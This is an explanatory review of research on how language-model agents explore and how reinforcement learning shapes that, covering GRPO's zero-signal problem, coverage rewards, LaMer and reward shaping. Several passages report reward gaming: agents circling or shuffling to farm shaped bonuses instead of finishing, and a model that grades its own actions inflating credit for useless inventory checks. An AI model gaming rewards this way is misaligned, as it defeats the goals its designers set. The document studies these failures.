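When the Terminal-Bench prompt told GPT-OSS-120B to find and run the file, it used the file in 95% of attempts and completed 82% of the tasks, so it was able to use a solution. But the instruction also gave it permission, so the result doesn't rule out the possibility that it otherwise avoided the file because using it seemed like cheating. A weaker prompt, which didn't name the file, is more informative. When the file first appeared, the harness inserted a question about whether anything the agent had seen might be relevant, and use rose from 37% to 53%.

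Agents also overlook evidence that no one could mistake for a leaked answer. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took command-line tasks with known solutions and changed something the solution relied on, such as by making a folder read-only. The tasks remained solvable, but the agents had to work out what had changed. GPT-5.5's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2 fell from 88.8% to 79.7%, and GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 75.9% to 46.6%. On two other sets of tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate fell by more than 20 percentage points.

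Some loss is natural, because the changed tasks take extra work even for an agent that notices the change. But telling the agents what had changed, without saying how to deal with it, recovered a substantial part of the loss. The agents had often already encountered evidence of the change. The weaker ones tended to repeat the approach that had failed and then stop early. GPT-5.5's results may be inflated, because Singh and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once after the change.

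### Knowing the better move and making another

An agent that overlooks a useful file may not have recognised that the file matters, or it may have recognised this and failed to act on it. The agent's written output can't fully distinguish between these cases. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead examined the numbers that three small models compute internally as they read their prompts.

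In one of their tasks, an agent has 24 moves to reach a goal on a 5-by-5 grid with obstacles. The prompt gives the goal's position and a full record of the cells seen so far. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B repeated a back-and-forth pattern in 81% of attempts and reached the goal in 13%. The larger Qwen2.5-32B repeated such a pattern in 42% and reached the goal in 58%.

Luo and colleagues trained a probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, to predict how far the agent would be from the goal after each possible move. In 34–58% of decisions, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in at most 1.8%. In WebShop, the simulated shop, they used the probe to compare pairs of products the agent could click on. The probe ranked the better product higher while the model chose the worse one in 40–44% of cases, and the reverse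 happened in 8–13%.

These figures show that the model's internal numbers contain enough information to choose well, but the model may not have computed the answer itself. The probe learned from over a thousand maps with the correct distances supplied, so it may compute part of the answer. It did rank moves correctly when a known obstacle forced a detour, so it wasn't just using the direction of the goal.

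Changing a model's internal numbers gives stronger evidence. Luo and colleagues worked out how these numbers shift when one move becomes better than another, and added that shift whenever the probe disagreed with the model. On 100 new maps, Qwen2.5-7B's successes rose from 14 to 30. The other two models' successes rose from 58 to 64 and from 59 to 68, which could be due to chance. Some of the gain came from outside the model, because the probe chose the direction of each shift and the harness replaced moves into known obstacles with the probe's best legal move.

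The experiment fits the written-map result, where the models had all the facts and did much better once a program had put those facts in usable form. It is weaker evidence about searching for something hidden, because the agent knew where the goal was and only had to get there. It also doesn't show what happens when an agent passes over a planted solution. The reminder that raised use of the file from 37% to 53% suggests that in some attempts the model could recognise the solution but didn't stop to consider it. Researchers could test whether this is also true of the remaining attempts by training a probe to detect when a model treats a file as relevant, then applying it when the planted file appears in a listing.

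## Training when every attempt scores zero

Training changes a model's weights, so it could teach the model to search better in any room. But the usual way of training agents compares attempts that scored well with attempts that scored badly. If the model never reaches the goal, every attempt scores zero, and there are no better attempts to learn from.

### Learning from a group of rollouts

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a common algorithm for training agents. The model attempts one task several times, and GRPO gives each rollout an advantage, a number that sets how strongly training reinforces the actions in it. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, write the advantage of rollout i as

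Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − m) / (s + ε)

Here Rᵢ is the reward for that rollout, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes the actions in a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model attempts the key hunt 16 times and reaches the goal once. The mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about 3.87, and each failure gets about −0.26. Every move in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training reinforces the wasted moves in the successful attempt along with the useful ones. It also discourages the moves in every failed attempt, even one where the model found the key but ran out of moves at the door.

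If all 16 attempts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. Each advantage is then (0 − 0)/(0 + ε) = 0, so the rewards don't change the weights. The same happens if all 16 succeed and score 1, because (1 − 1)/(0 + ε) is also 0. GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, which can still change the weights, but only by pulling the model back towards the original.

A score that falls with the number of steps, like DoorKey's, lets training favor faster attempts over slower ones even when every attempt succeeds. It doesn't help when every attempt fails, because they all score zero.

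### Why a little initial ability matters

If each rollout succeeds with probability p, a group of 16 contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. At a success rate of 0.1%, that probability is about 1.6%, or one group in 63. At 20%, it is about 97%. The table shows how many groups contain both successes and failures, and so provide a training signal.

| Success rate | Groups of 16 with mixed results |
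|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 20% | 97% |
| 50% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 56% |
| 99% | 15% |

Early progress therefore speeds up later progress. A model whose success rate rises from 0.1% to 1% gets about nine times as many useful groups from the same number of attempts. A model that starts much lower may never begin to improve. Ye and colleagues trained for up to 300 steps with 128 rollouts per step, or up to 38,400 rollouts. A model that succeeds on average once in 100,000 attempts would have a 68% chance of failing all 38,400.

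Larger groups help, but they take a lot of compute. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group needs 693 rollouts to have an even chance of containing a success.

A model's average success rate also doesn't show how much it can learn from its attempts. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B completed 4.9% of the science tasks in ScienceWorld. If every task were equally hard for it, about a third of groups of eight attempts at the same task would contain at least one success. If it always completed the same 4.9% of tasks and never the others, every group would be all successes or all failures, and the model would learn nothing from GRPO. In practice it improved to 43.9%, so many groups must have been mixed.

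A model can gain the initial ability by copying a searcher that already works. Schmied and colleagues tested this in a game like the five-button test, where the player looks for the button that gives the most reward. They recorded 32,000 runs by a standard program that favours buttons it has rarely tried, and trained a small Gemma 2 model to imitate them. The model then played about as well as the program. Imitation needs no reward, but someone must already have worked out how to search.

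### Less coverage after task training

Even when training gets started, it can narrow what a model explores. Ye and colleagues measured this by telling agents to explore three text environments for up to 100 steps, with no task to complete. The environments were ScienceWorld, the household simulator ALFWorld, and TextCraft, a game about gathering materials and crafting items.

For each environment, a program used the simulator's internal state to list checkpoints: places, important objects, and things the agent could do with them. An agent covers a checkpoint when the text of its attempt shows that it has been to the place, examined or handled the object, or carried out the action. The agent's score is the share of checkpoints it covers, calculated without a language model as judge.

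The table shows coverage and the average number of steps used. "Task training" means GRPO with a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextCraft | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.3%, 37 steps | 32.1%, 63 steps | 15.2%, 51 steps | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task training | 11.2%, 12 steps | 15.4%, 7 steps | 11.3%, 9 steps | 12.6% |
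| Qwen3-4B | 35.5%, 19 steps | 29.3%, 88 steps | 20.6%, 22 steps | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-4B after task training | 32.8%, 36 steps | 12.9%, 43 steps | 10.8%, 15 steps | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.8%, 62 steps | 89.3%, 98 steps | 82.5%, 97 steps | 89.5% |

Much of the fall came from stopping early. After task training, Qwen2.5-7B used only 7 to 12 of its 100 steps. In one example, a task-trained agent looked at a bedroom once, replied "done", and then wrote a summary saying that it needed to explore.

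An agent that quits when it has no task may still be able to search when it has one. The same training raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 30.9% to 84.6% on ordinary ALFWorld tasks, which often require the agent to look for an object. The training seems to have weakened exploration for its own sake more than the ability to find a named object in a familiar kind of house. Early stopping can't fully explain the weaker exploration, though, because in ALFWorld the trained Qwen3-4B took nearly twice as many steps as the untrained model and still covered slightly less.

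The task-trained agents also had trouble when an ordinary task went wrong. In one attempt, an agent tried to cool a mug with a fridge while standing somewhere else. The simulator returned a message that nothing had happened, and the agent repeated the command until it ran out of steps.

### Mixing task attempts with exploration

To counter the loss of coverage, Ye and colleagues mixed ordinary task attempts with exploration attempts, in which the reward was the share of checkpoints covered. They used five task attempts for each exploration attempt. Two exploration attempts rarely cover exactly the same share, so their rewards usually differ even if the model can't yet complete any task.

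The table gives Qwen3-4B's average success rate on tasks in the three environments. For the last column, the agent explored without a task, wrote a summary, and then attempted the task with that summary in its prompt.

| Training | Task attempted directly | Task attempted after exploring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Coverage only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Mixed | 77.2% | 79.5% |

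Training on coverage alone doubled task success, without any reward for completing tasks. On ScienceWorld, it raised the success rate from 5.2% to 26.1%. If all tasks were equally hard, that would increase the share of 16-attempt groups with at least one success from about 57% to 99%. Rewarding coverage could therefore give a model the initial ability that task training needs.

Mixed training scored 3.3 points higher than task-only training when the agent attempted tasks directly. This is the fairer comparison, because an agent that explores first gets extra steps. Nearly all the gain came from ALFWorld (84.6% to 90.5%) and TextCraft (82.2% to 85.9%), while ScienceWorld barely changed. The researchers tried six ratios on ALFWorld, and the five-to-one ratio scored best. They reported the same ALFWorld scores in the main comparison, so some of the ALFWorld gain may come from picking the best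 run.

Mixed training changed how agents failed. In failed attempts, the rate of repeated actions was 63.4% for the task-only model and 24.9% for the mixed one. The error recovery rate was zero for the task-only model and 20.1% for the mixed one. The two models failed on different sets of tasks, which may partly explain the differences.

### Finishing tasks without learning the surroundings

An agent can complete a task and still know little about where it has been. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* using Task2Quiz, in which agents attempt a set of tasks in a text world and then answer questions about that world. The 30 worlds have 3 to 20 rooms each, with locked doors and containers, and keys that open nothing. The tasks lead the agent through as much of each world as possible. The questions cover where things are, how rooms connect,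 which key fits which lock, and whether an object is open, closed or locked.

| Model | Tasks completed | All questions correct | Questions on hidden properties correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% | 35.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% | 27.6% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% | 43.7% |

GPT-5.1 completed twice as many tasks as Qwen3-32B but answered fewer questions correctly. The models did worst on properties that an agent can discover only by trying something, such as whether a box is locked. Liu and colleagues blame training that rewards agents for finishing with as few actions as possible.

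The scores don't establish that explanation. If an agent never did what was needed to learn a fact, the marking program treats the question as unanswerable for that agent. An agent that saw little can therefore score well by recognising what it doesn't know, which may have helped Qwen3-32B. A low score on hidden properties may also mean the models guessed when they should have said they couldn't tell. The experiment compared finished models without training any, so it can't show what caused the gap. It does show that success on tasks is a poor measure of how much an agent has learned about its surroundings.

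### Agents that stop asking useful questions

*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in training agents to ask questions. In MediQ, one of the paper's tasks, the agent reads a short description of a patient, asks the patient questions, and then picks an answer to a medical question. It gets a reward only if the answer is right.

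As training went on, the reward rose but the agent's questions didn't bring in more new facts. Zou and colleagues attribute this to "information self-locking", in which two weaknesses reinforce each other. A good question earns credit only if the agent uses the reply, so an agent that ignores replies has no reason to ask better questions. An agent that asks poor questions gets few useful replies, so it has little chance to learn to use them.

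To test how much the agent relied on the patient, they replaced every reply with "Unknown".

| Model | Correct with real replies | Correct with "Unknown" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.3% | 30.5% | 10.8 points |
| After training | 61.0% | 55.5% | 5.5 points |

The trained model did better with no replies than the untrained model did with real ones, so it had mostly learned to answer from the opening description. This is partly a real improvement, and a model that guesses well has less to gain from asking. But the trained model was also more likely to stick to its first judgement.

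To test this explanation further, the researchers held the questions fixed and had either the agent or a stronger method interpret the replies. Better questions correlated much more strongly with higher rewards when the stronger method did the interpreting. This supports the idea that an agent's poor use of replies hides the value of its good questions.

AReW changes how training divides credit among the steps of an attempt. A simple rule marks each step as helpful, unhelpful or neither. For example, a question is helpful if the patient's reply contains new evidence. Training then adds λ/P to the advantage of each of the P helpful steps and subtracts λ/N from that of each of the N unhelpful ones, where λ sets the strength. With two helpful questions, four unhelpful ones and λ = 1, each helpful question gains 0.5 and each unhelpful one loses 0.25, so the changes sum to zero. The reward stays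 the same. This adjustment still works when every attempt fails, provided an attempt contains both helpful and unhelpful steps.

With this change, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 50.5 to 61.3 on MediQ, from 21.3 to 42.3 on a hard troubleshooting task, and from 18.3 to 80.3 on a task about working out a user's preferences. The last figure looks unstable, because training runs on that task seem to vary a great deal by chance. When the researchers reversed 10% of the marks, the score dropped to 40.0, but with 20% reversed it was 65.0. With half reversed, the marks held no information, yet the model still scored 30.3. The overall pattern is more convincing, since the change improved results in 27 of 28 comparisons.

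An agent can also settle on the easiest source of reward when it can rely on other people. In a simulated telephone-support task, both the agent and the customer could carry out repairs. With ordinary training, the agent increasingly talked the customer through the repair and used its own tools less. It solved some problems this way but did badly on those that needed its own tools. AReW raised the agent's average reward from 0.20 to 0.50.

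### Less variety when agents reason first

Most language-model agents write some reasoning before each action. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, found that this can make training less effective. They measured action entropy, which is low when the model is nearly certain which action it will write. During training on ALFWorld, entropy was lower when the model had reasoned first, an effect they call "exploration contraction".

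Leaving out the reasoning when training agents with GRPO raised success on ALFWorld from 72.8% to 83.6% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 77.6% to 86.8% for one with 7 billion. With PPO, an algorithm that doesn't compare attempts within a group, the smaller model lost 3.2 points without reasoning and the larger one gained 1.9. GPT-4o, which had no such training, fell from 45.0% to 22.7% without reasoning.

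An agent can explore just as much even when its entropy at each step is lower. Suppose it decides to search the fridge in half of its attempts and the drawers in the other half. Once it has written down its decision, its next action is almost certain, so the entropy of that action is near zero, but the attempts still cover both places. Zhang and Zhang argue that different lines of reasoning often lead to the same action. Their entropy measure can't confirm this, because it measures how uncertain the action is after one particular line of reasoning.

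They also tried a compromise in which the model acts first and explains afterwards during the first stage of training, then switches to reasoning before it acts. The two model sizes scored 83% and 86% on ALFWorld, no better than without reasoning. However, the agent's decisions are easier to check because it ends up reasoning before it acts.

Reasoning made models explore more in the button game. Schmied and colleagues gave ten buttons and 50 presses to Gemma 2 models that had not been trained on the game. Without reasoning, the models tried about 25% of the buttons. With reasoning, the smallest model tried 40% and the two larger ones tried 65%. A model that writes "I haven't pressed orange yet" will almost certainly press orange next, so reasoning can lower the entropy of a single action while increasing coverage over the whole run.

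### Training a model out of greedy choices

Even with reasoning, the models in the button game were greedy: they kept pressing the best button they had tried so far. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to calculate which button a standard exploration program would choose. It was right 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases it pressed the best button it had already tried instead.

Reinforcement learning reduced this greediness. After 30,000 updates, the smallest model's coverage, the share of buttons it tried, was about 12 percentage points higher than before training. Coverage fell at first, so ending the experiment earlier would have made training appear to suppress exploration. Adding a bonus of 1 for trying each new button raised coverage from 50% to 70%.

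The game's design allowed training to reward exploration. Each press earned an immediate reward, so there were no long stretches of zeros. The model had 50 presses per run, and training credited each press with the rewards that came after it, so a press that found a better button could earn credit from all the later presses of that button. The best button changed from game to game, so the model couldn't simply memorise it. In a search that ends at the first success, a useful discovery earns nothing if it comes too late to lead to that success.

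### Giving a failed attempt credit for a later success

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LaMer, a training method that can give a failed attempt credit for what the agent found. The agent gets up to three attempts at the same task, starting from the same state each time and stopping once it succeeds. After a failure, it writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the next prompt includes that reflection and a record of the earlier attempts.

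Ordinary training would score each attempt separately. LaMer calculates the return for an action in attempt n as

rewards from then on in attempt n + γ × (return of attempt n + 1) + γ² × (return of attempt n + 2) + …

The researchers usually set γ to 0.6. Suppose an agent spends its first attempt at the key hunt searching the room and finds the key just as its moves run out. It notes where the key is, makes a mistake at the door on its second attempt, and reaches the goal on its third. Ignoring a separate discount for the number of steps, actions in the third attempt get a return of 1, those in the second 0.6, and those in the first 0.36. With ordinary training, the first two attempts would get 0.

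Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), MineSweeper (a game about avoiding hidden mines) and WebShop (the simulated online shop). The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, the best of the ordinary training methods they tested. It shows the share of tasks each model solved on its first attempt and within three attempts.

| Task | GiGPO, first attempt | GiGPO, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
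|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

With three attempts, LaMer beat GiGPO by about 12 points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on WebShop. On the first attempt, it trailed GiGPO by about 8 points on MineSweeper and 6 on WebShop, the two tasks where the agent has to uncover hidden information. LaMer had learned to give up some immediate success for information it could use later, which helps only if the agent can try again.

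In MineSweeper, clicking on a mine ends the attempt but shows where that mine is. Sokoban has no hidden information, so the gain there must come from better planning or from learning from mistakes.

Much of the improvement came from the written reflections. When the agent saw only the record of its earlier attempts, it solved 34.8% of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts. With only the reflections, it solved 56.4%, slightly more than with both. The agent also did best with reflections alone on the other two tasks.

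The model could apply what it learned to some new tasks. Jiang and colleagues trained models on four kinds of ALFWorld chore and tested them on two others. On chores that involved cooling an object, the success rate was 58.1% with ordinary training and 81.0% with LaMer. On chores that involved moving two objects, the rates were 36.0% and 50.2%, respectively.

LaMer used the same number of attempts as ordinary training, but ran them as eight series of three instead of 24 separate attempts. Training took about twice as long, because each attempt in a series has to wait for the one before. Like GRPO, LaMer learns nothing when all 24 attempts fail, because every return is zero.

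### Whether training suppresses exploration or teaches it

Rewarding an agent for completing tasks reinforces whatever actions raise its score. Exploration persists if it raises the score before scoring ends, as it does over 50 presses of a button or three attempts at a puzzle. If a familiar routine usually works and each attempt is scored separately, training will tend to favour the routine.

The best evidence that ordinary training narrows behaviour comes from the repeated attempts in LaMer's experiments. Two more attempts raised the success rate of the model trained with GiGPO by only 2 to 3 percentage points. In Sokoban, two more attempts nearly doubled the untrained model's success rate, from 6.8% to 12.9%. The GiGPO model mostly failed the same puzzles again, although LaMer's results show that a model of the same size could learn to solve many of them. This evidence is stronger than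 the fall in coverage that Ye and colleagues measured, because it comes from the tasks the model was trained to do.

Training a model heavily to complete tasks doesn't always narrow what it explores. Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5% of the checkpoints when it had no task. Anthropic hasn't published enough about the model's training to show why. The models that lost coverage were much smaller, which may explain some of the difference.

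There is good evidence that training can teach small models to explore environments like the ones they trained in. Several methods worked, including coverage rewards, credit for useful questions and credit across attempts. The transfer tests used the same simulators, so they don't show that a model trained to explore a simulated house would be better at searching a large program.

These experiments also began with models that sometimes succeeded. The lowest starting success rate in LaMer's main comparison was 1.4%, on WebShop. At that rate, if all tasks were equally hard, about 29% of groups of 24 attempts would contain at least one success. At 0.01%, only about one group in 400 would, and neither ordinary training nor LaMer would give the model much to learn from.

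## Adding rewards for partial progress

If every attempt at the key hunt fails, a designer can still give some attempts a higher score than others by rewarding part of the task, such as picking up the key or moving closer to it. The extra rewards in Messenger had a similar purpose, but the model only read them in its prompt. When such rewards are used in training, the agent learns whatever behaviour collects the most reward, which may not include finishing the task.

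### Rewards that cancel out

In a corridor of five cells, a key is in cell 1, the agent starts in cell 3, a locked door fills cell 4, and the goal is in cell 5. The agent picks up the key by stepping onto it and opens the door by walking into it with the key. The quickest solution takes six moves, two to the left and four to the right. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

A designer can shape this task safely with a potential, written Φ, which gives every state a number for how promising it is. Here, let Φ be minus the number of moves still needed. It is −6 at the start and 0 at the goal. The state includes what the agent carries, so cell 3 has a potential of −6 without the key and −2 with it. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

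F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the usual discount on later rewards. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, the first step towards the key earns −5 − (−6) = 1, and stepping back costs 1. Pacing up and down therefore earns nothing. Every route to the goal collects 6 in added reward, whether it takes six moves or sixty, because each potential along the way is added once and subtracted once.

The same cancellation works with discounting. Over n moves, the added rewards sum to

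(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = γⁿΦₙ − Φ₀

If the designer sets the potential to 0 wherever an attempt ends, only −Φ₀ remains, which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions. This changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999.

An arbitrary bonus has no such guarantee. Suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.1 for each step towards the key and no penalty for stepping away. An agent that shuffles between cells 3 and 2 for 100 moves collects 5 points, while one that solves the task in six moves collects 1.2. The best policy is now to keep shuffling and never pick up the key. A single bonus for picking up the key would prevent this, but it could still make the agent prefer a slow route that collects a key to a quick route that doesn't need one.

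Potential-based shaping moves reward earlier, which helps algorithms that assign credit to individual moves. It helps less with GRPO, which compares the total rewards of whole attempts. If the potential is 0 at the end of every attempt, shaping adds the same total to all attempts from the same start, so the model still learns nothing from a group of failures. To make the totals differ, the designer has to keep the potential of the final state, so that a failed attempt scores more if it ends nearer the goal. This gives up part of the guarantee that shaping won't change which policy is best, because an agent with little chance of finishing may now prefer to stop close to the goal instead of trying a risky route.

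### Distance through a wall

The guarantee holds for any potential, but a bad one can slow learning. Suppose the agent stands against a wall, with the goal two cells to the east on the other side. The only doorway is four cells north. To reach the goal, the agent must move four cells north, two east and four south, which takes ten moves.

If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, ignoring the wall, it starts at −2. Each of the four moves north gives a reward of −1, and each of the remaining six gives +1. The total is 2, as it is for every route to the goal, but an agent that follows the immediate reward turns back after one step. If the potential uses walking distance, it starts at −10 and each of the ten moves gives +1. The designer needs a map of the walls to calculate walking distance, but only the coordinates of the agent and the goal to calculate the misleading version.

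### Rewards written by a language model

Writing a good reward by hand takes skill and repeated testing. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write the rewards instead. The agents that trained on these rewards were small neural networks, not language models. They started with no knowledge and learned with PPO.

Haiku read a description of the task and wrote a short program that added rewards based on information such as the agent's position and what it was carrying. The agent then trained for 3,000 attempts. In the revised version, the researchers first trained an agent for 500 attempts and sent Haiku the results with warnings about likely faults, up to three times. Haiku could write any bonus, so its rewards lacked the guarantee that comes with a potential.

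The table shows success over the last 100 training attempts, averaged over ten runs, for seven of the nine grid tasks.

| Task | No shaping | Haiku, written once | Haiku, revised | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 5 × 5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
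| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Shaping helped most in DoorKey and KeyCorridor, where the key and the door are obvious milestones. In FourRooms, the agent only has to find its way to a goal, so there are no such milestones, and agents did best without shaping. In BlockedUnlockPickup, the agent has to move a ball out of the way before it can use the key, open the door and fetch a box. Agents completed that sequence in at most 0.8% of attempts with any set of rewards.

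Some of Haiku's rewards let the agent collect points without reaching the goal. One program for the 8-by-8 DoorKey gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, succeeding about 5% of the time. With the task's default limit of 640 steps, an agent that moves forward on half of them collects 6.4 points, while reaching the goal gives at most 1. Success depended much more on the program than on luck in training. When Wang and colleagues trained agents with every pairing of five programs and five random seeds, the choice of program accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success on this task.

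The rise on KeyCorridor from 31.2% to 86.7% may be due to the prompt rather than the revision, because only the revised version's prompt included a list of common mistakes. When the researchers put the same list and a full description of the interface in the prompt for the first draft, the draft reached 52.1%, and revising it gave 46.5%. With Claude Opus 5 as the writer, success went from 84.2% for the draft to 99.9% after revision. Across three models and two tasks, none of the six comparisons between draft and revision was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Revising from the success rate and average reward alone, without the list, gave only 11.5% on KeyCorridor.

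The 86.7% may also have been lucky, since smaller reruns of the same procedure averaged between 35% and 71%. Longer training can't explain the gain, however, because agents without shaping reached only 12.9% when they got as many attempts as the revised version used in total. The researchers also used the smallest of the six KeyCorridor layouts, so the result is weak evidence about finding a key in a large building.

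Haiku received an automatic warning that the agent might be farming rewards whenever the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. An agent that has learned to fetch the key but not yet to use it also meets these conditions, so the two numbers alone can't distinguish reward farming from partial progress. In a test with three runs per version, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100% when the researchers removed this warning. Three runs are few, but the result is consistent with false alarms causing Haiku to rewrite rewards that were working.

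### Rewards for seeing something new

A designer who can't identify useful milestones can instead reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Random network distillation, or RND, does this with two neural networks. A fixed network with random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a predictor network learns to reproduce them. The predictor makes larger errors on unfamiliar observations, so RND rewards the agent in proportion to the error.

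Wang and colleagues set the coefficient on RND's novelty reward to 0.1 without tuning it, and agents did worse on both DoorKey tasks. Success fell from 99.8% to 13.2% on the small grid and from 2.3% to 0.1% on the larger one. The novelty reward probably outweighed the reward for finishing. Agents can get the novelty reward at every step, but they get the reward for finishing only once, and finishing stops them from collecting more novelty rewards. With a coefficient of 0.01, agents succeeded in every attempt on the small grid, which supports this explanation. They succeeded in only 0.9% of attempts on the larger grid, so a weaker bonus wasn't enough to get them through a longer search.

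Combining novelty with a language model's advice has given mixed results. In *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025) also used the 8-by-8 DoorKey. They rewarded a small network for surprising observations and for how much each new view helped with the goal, which Llama 3.2 rated from 0 to 10. They concluded that the combination worked better than novelty alone, but they ran each version only three times. With novelty alone, one run averaged above 0.6, the best of all six, one reached 0.2 to 0.4, and one stayed near zero. With the rating added, two runs reached 0.3 to 0.5 and one stayed below 0.2. The runs varied too much to show which version is better.

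### People exploring without a score

People often explore well without a score. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 with artificial agents in Crafter, a game like Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools and try to stay alive. The people played for up to 20 minutes. They learned what the buttons did, but the game gave them no objective and showed no score.

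The agents were small networks, not language models, and each trained for a million steps. Some earned rewards for reaching new or varied states. Others earned a point the first time they unlocked each achievement in a game, such as making a tool, and their reward was adjusted slightly when they gained or lost health.

Adults scored higher on average than the novelty-seeking agents on all five measures of exploration, including the share of the map visited and the range of achievements unlocked. The agents with achievement rewards beat the novelty-seeking agents on most measures and did about as well as adults on achievements per game. The agents needed over 100 times as many interactions as people to reach similar performance.

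Prior knowledge could explain much of that difference. People know that trees give wood and pickaxes break stone, and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft. But experience with the game can't be the whole explanation, since 77% of the children had played it and still did worse than adults on most measures.

The researchers also calculated three quantities that designers use as rewards for exploring:

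- Entropy is high when a player spreads its time over many different states.
- Information gain is high when the player's actions and their results are ones it has rarely seen.
- Empowerment is high when the player's choice of action makes a large, predictable difference to what happens next.

In the preprint, only entropy and empowerment were consistently linked to how far people got. In the final version (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November, entropy, empowerment and information gain were all linked to it, though the link for information gain was weaker in children. A player can raise its information gain by trying many actions that do nothing, which would make information gain a poorer guide.

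Entropy rose quickly and levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. This suggests rewarding an agent for variety at first and for control later, but the study didn't train any agents that way. Its evidence is a set of correlations in a small group of people.

### Distance and discoveries in simulated buildings

Researchers have also added progress rewards when training language models themselves. In *ZeroVLN*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that reads images and text, to follow written directions through simulated buildings. The model describes where to go, and a smaller network turns the description into movement.

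The simulator measures the walking distance d from the agent to the goal. The agent's proximity is D/(D + d), where D is the distance at the start, so proximity is 0.5 at the start and 1 at the goal. (If the agent starts less than a metre from the goal, D is one metre.) After each action, the agent earns the change in its proximity. If it starts 10 metres away and fails with 5 metres left, it has earned 10/15 − 0.5, or about 0.17. If it ends 20 metres away, it has lost about 0.17.

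This is potential-based shaping with γ = 1, so walking towards the goal and back earns nothing. The designers kept the potential of the final position, so two failed attempts usually get different totals and training can compare them. The agent also earns 1 for first reaching the goal area, 1 for success, and 0.01 for each new task-relevant object it sees. The discovery reward stops after five objects so that the agent can't keep collecting it indefinitely.

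On three sets of directions, training raised the success rate from 17.0% to 52.7% (R2R), from 18.7% to 51.4% (RxR), and from 36.9% to 51.3% (SAGE-3D). These gains come from the whole reinforcement-learning stage, including the rewards for arriving and succeeding. Huang and colleagues found that removing either the distance reward or the discovery reward made training weaker or less stable, but they showed this only in charts. The model also succeeded fairly often before this stage, so the experiment doesn't show that progress rewards can start learning from nothing.

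To calculate these rewards, the simulator needs data on where the goal is, which paths are walkable and which objects matter. The trained agent works only from the directions, its camera and a record of its own movements.

### A model that grades its own actions

A language model can also supply the missing feedback by judging its own attempts. *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of this, called MISE. One of the paper's tests is a text game in which the agent explores a house and cooks a meal. Chopping a tomato earns points, but reading the cookbook and picking up the knife earn none.

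After each attempt, the model reads the full transcript and grades every action as 1 or −1. Seeing the whole attempt helps it grade actions whose usefulness becomes clearer later, such as picking up a knife that the recipe turns out to need. Training uses these grades alongside the game's own score.

A model's grades of its own actions can be badly biased. LLaMA3-8B graded checking its inventory favorably in 81% of cases, although this rarely brought the meal closer to done. When it trained on its own grades, inventory checks rose from 8.5% of its actions to 24.3%.

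MISE counters this with a calibration reward. It compares p, the share of actions the model graded as useful, with q, the share of the available points that the attempt earned. The model gets

2 × clip(1.2 − 2|q − p|) − 1

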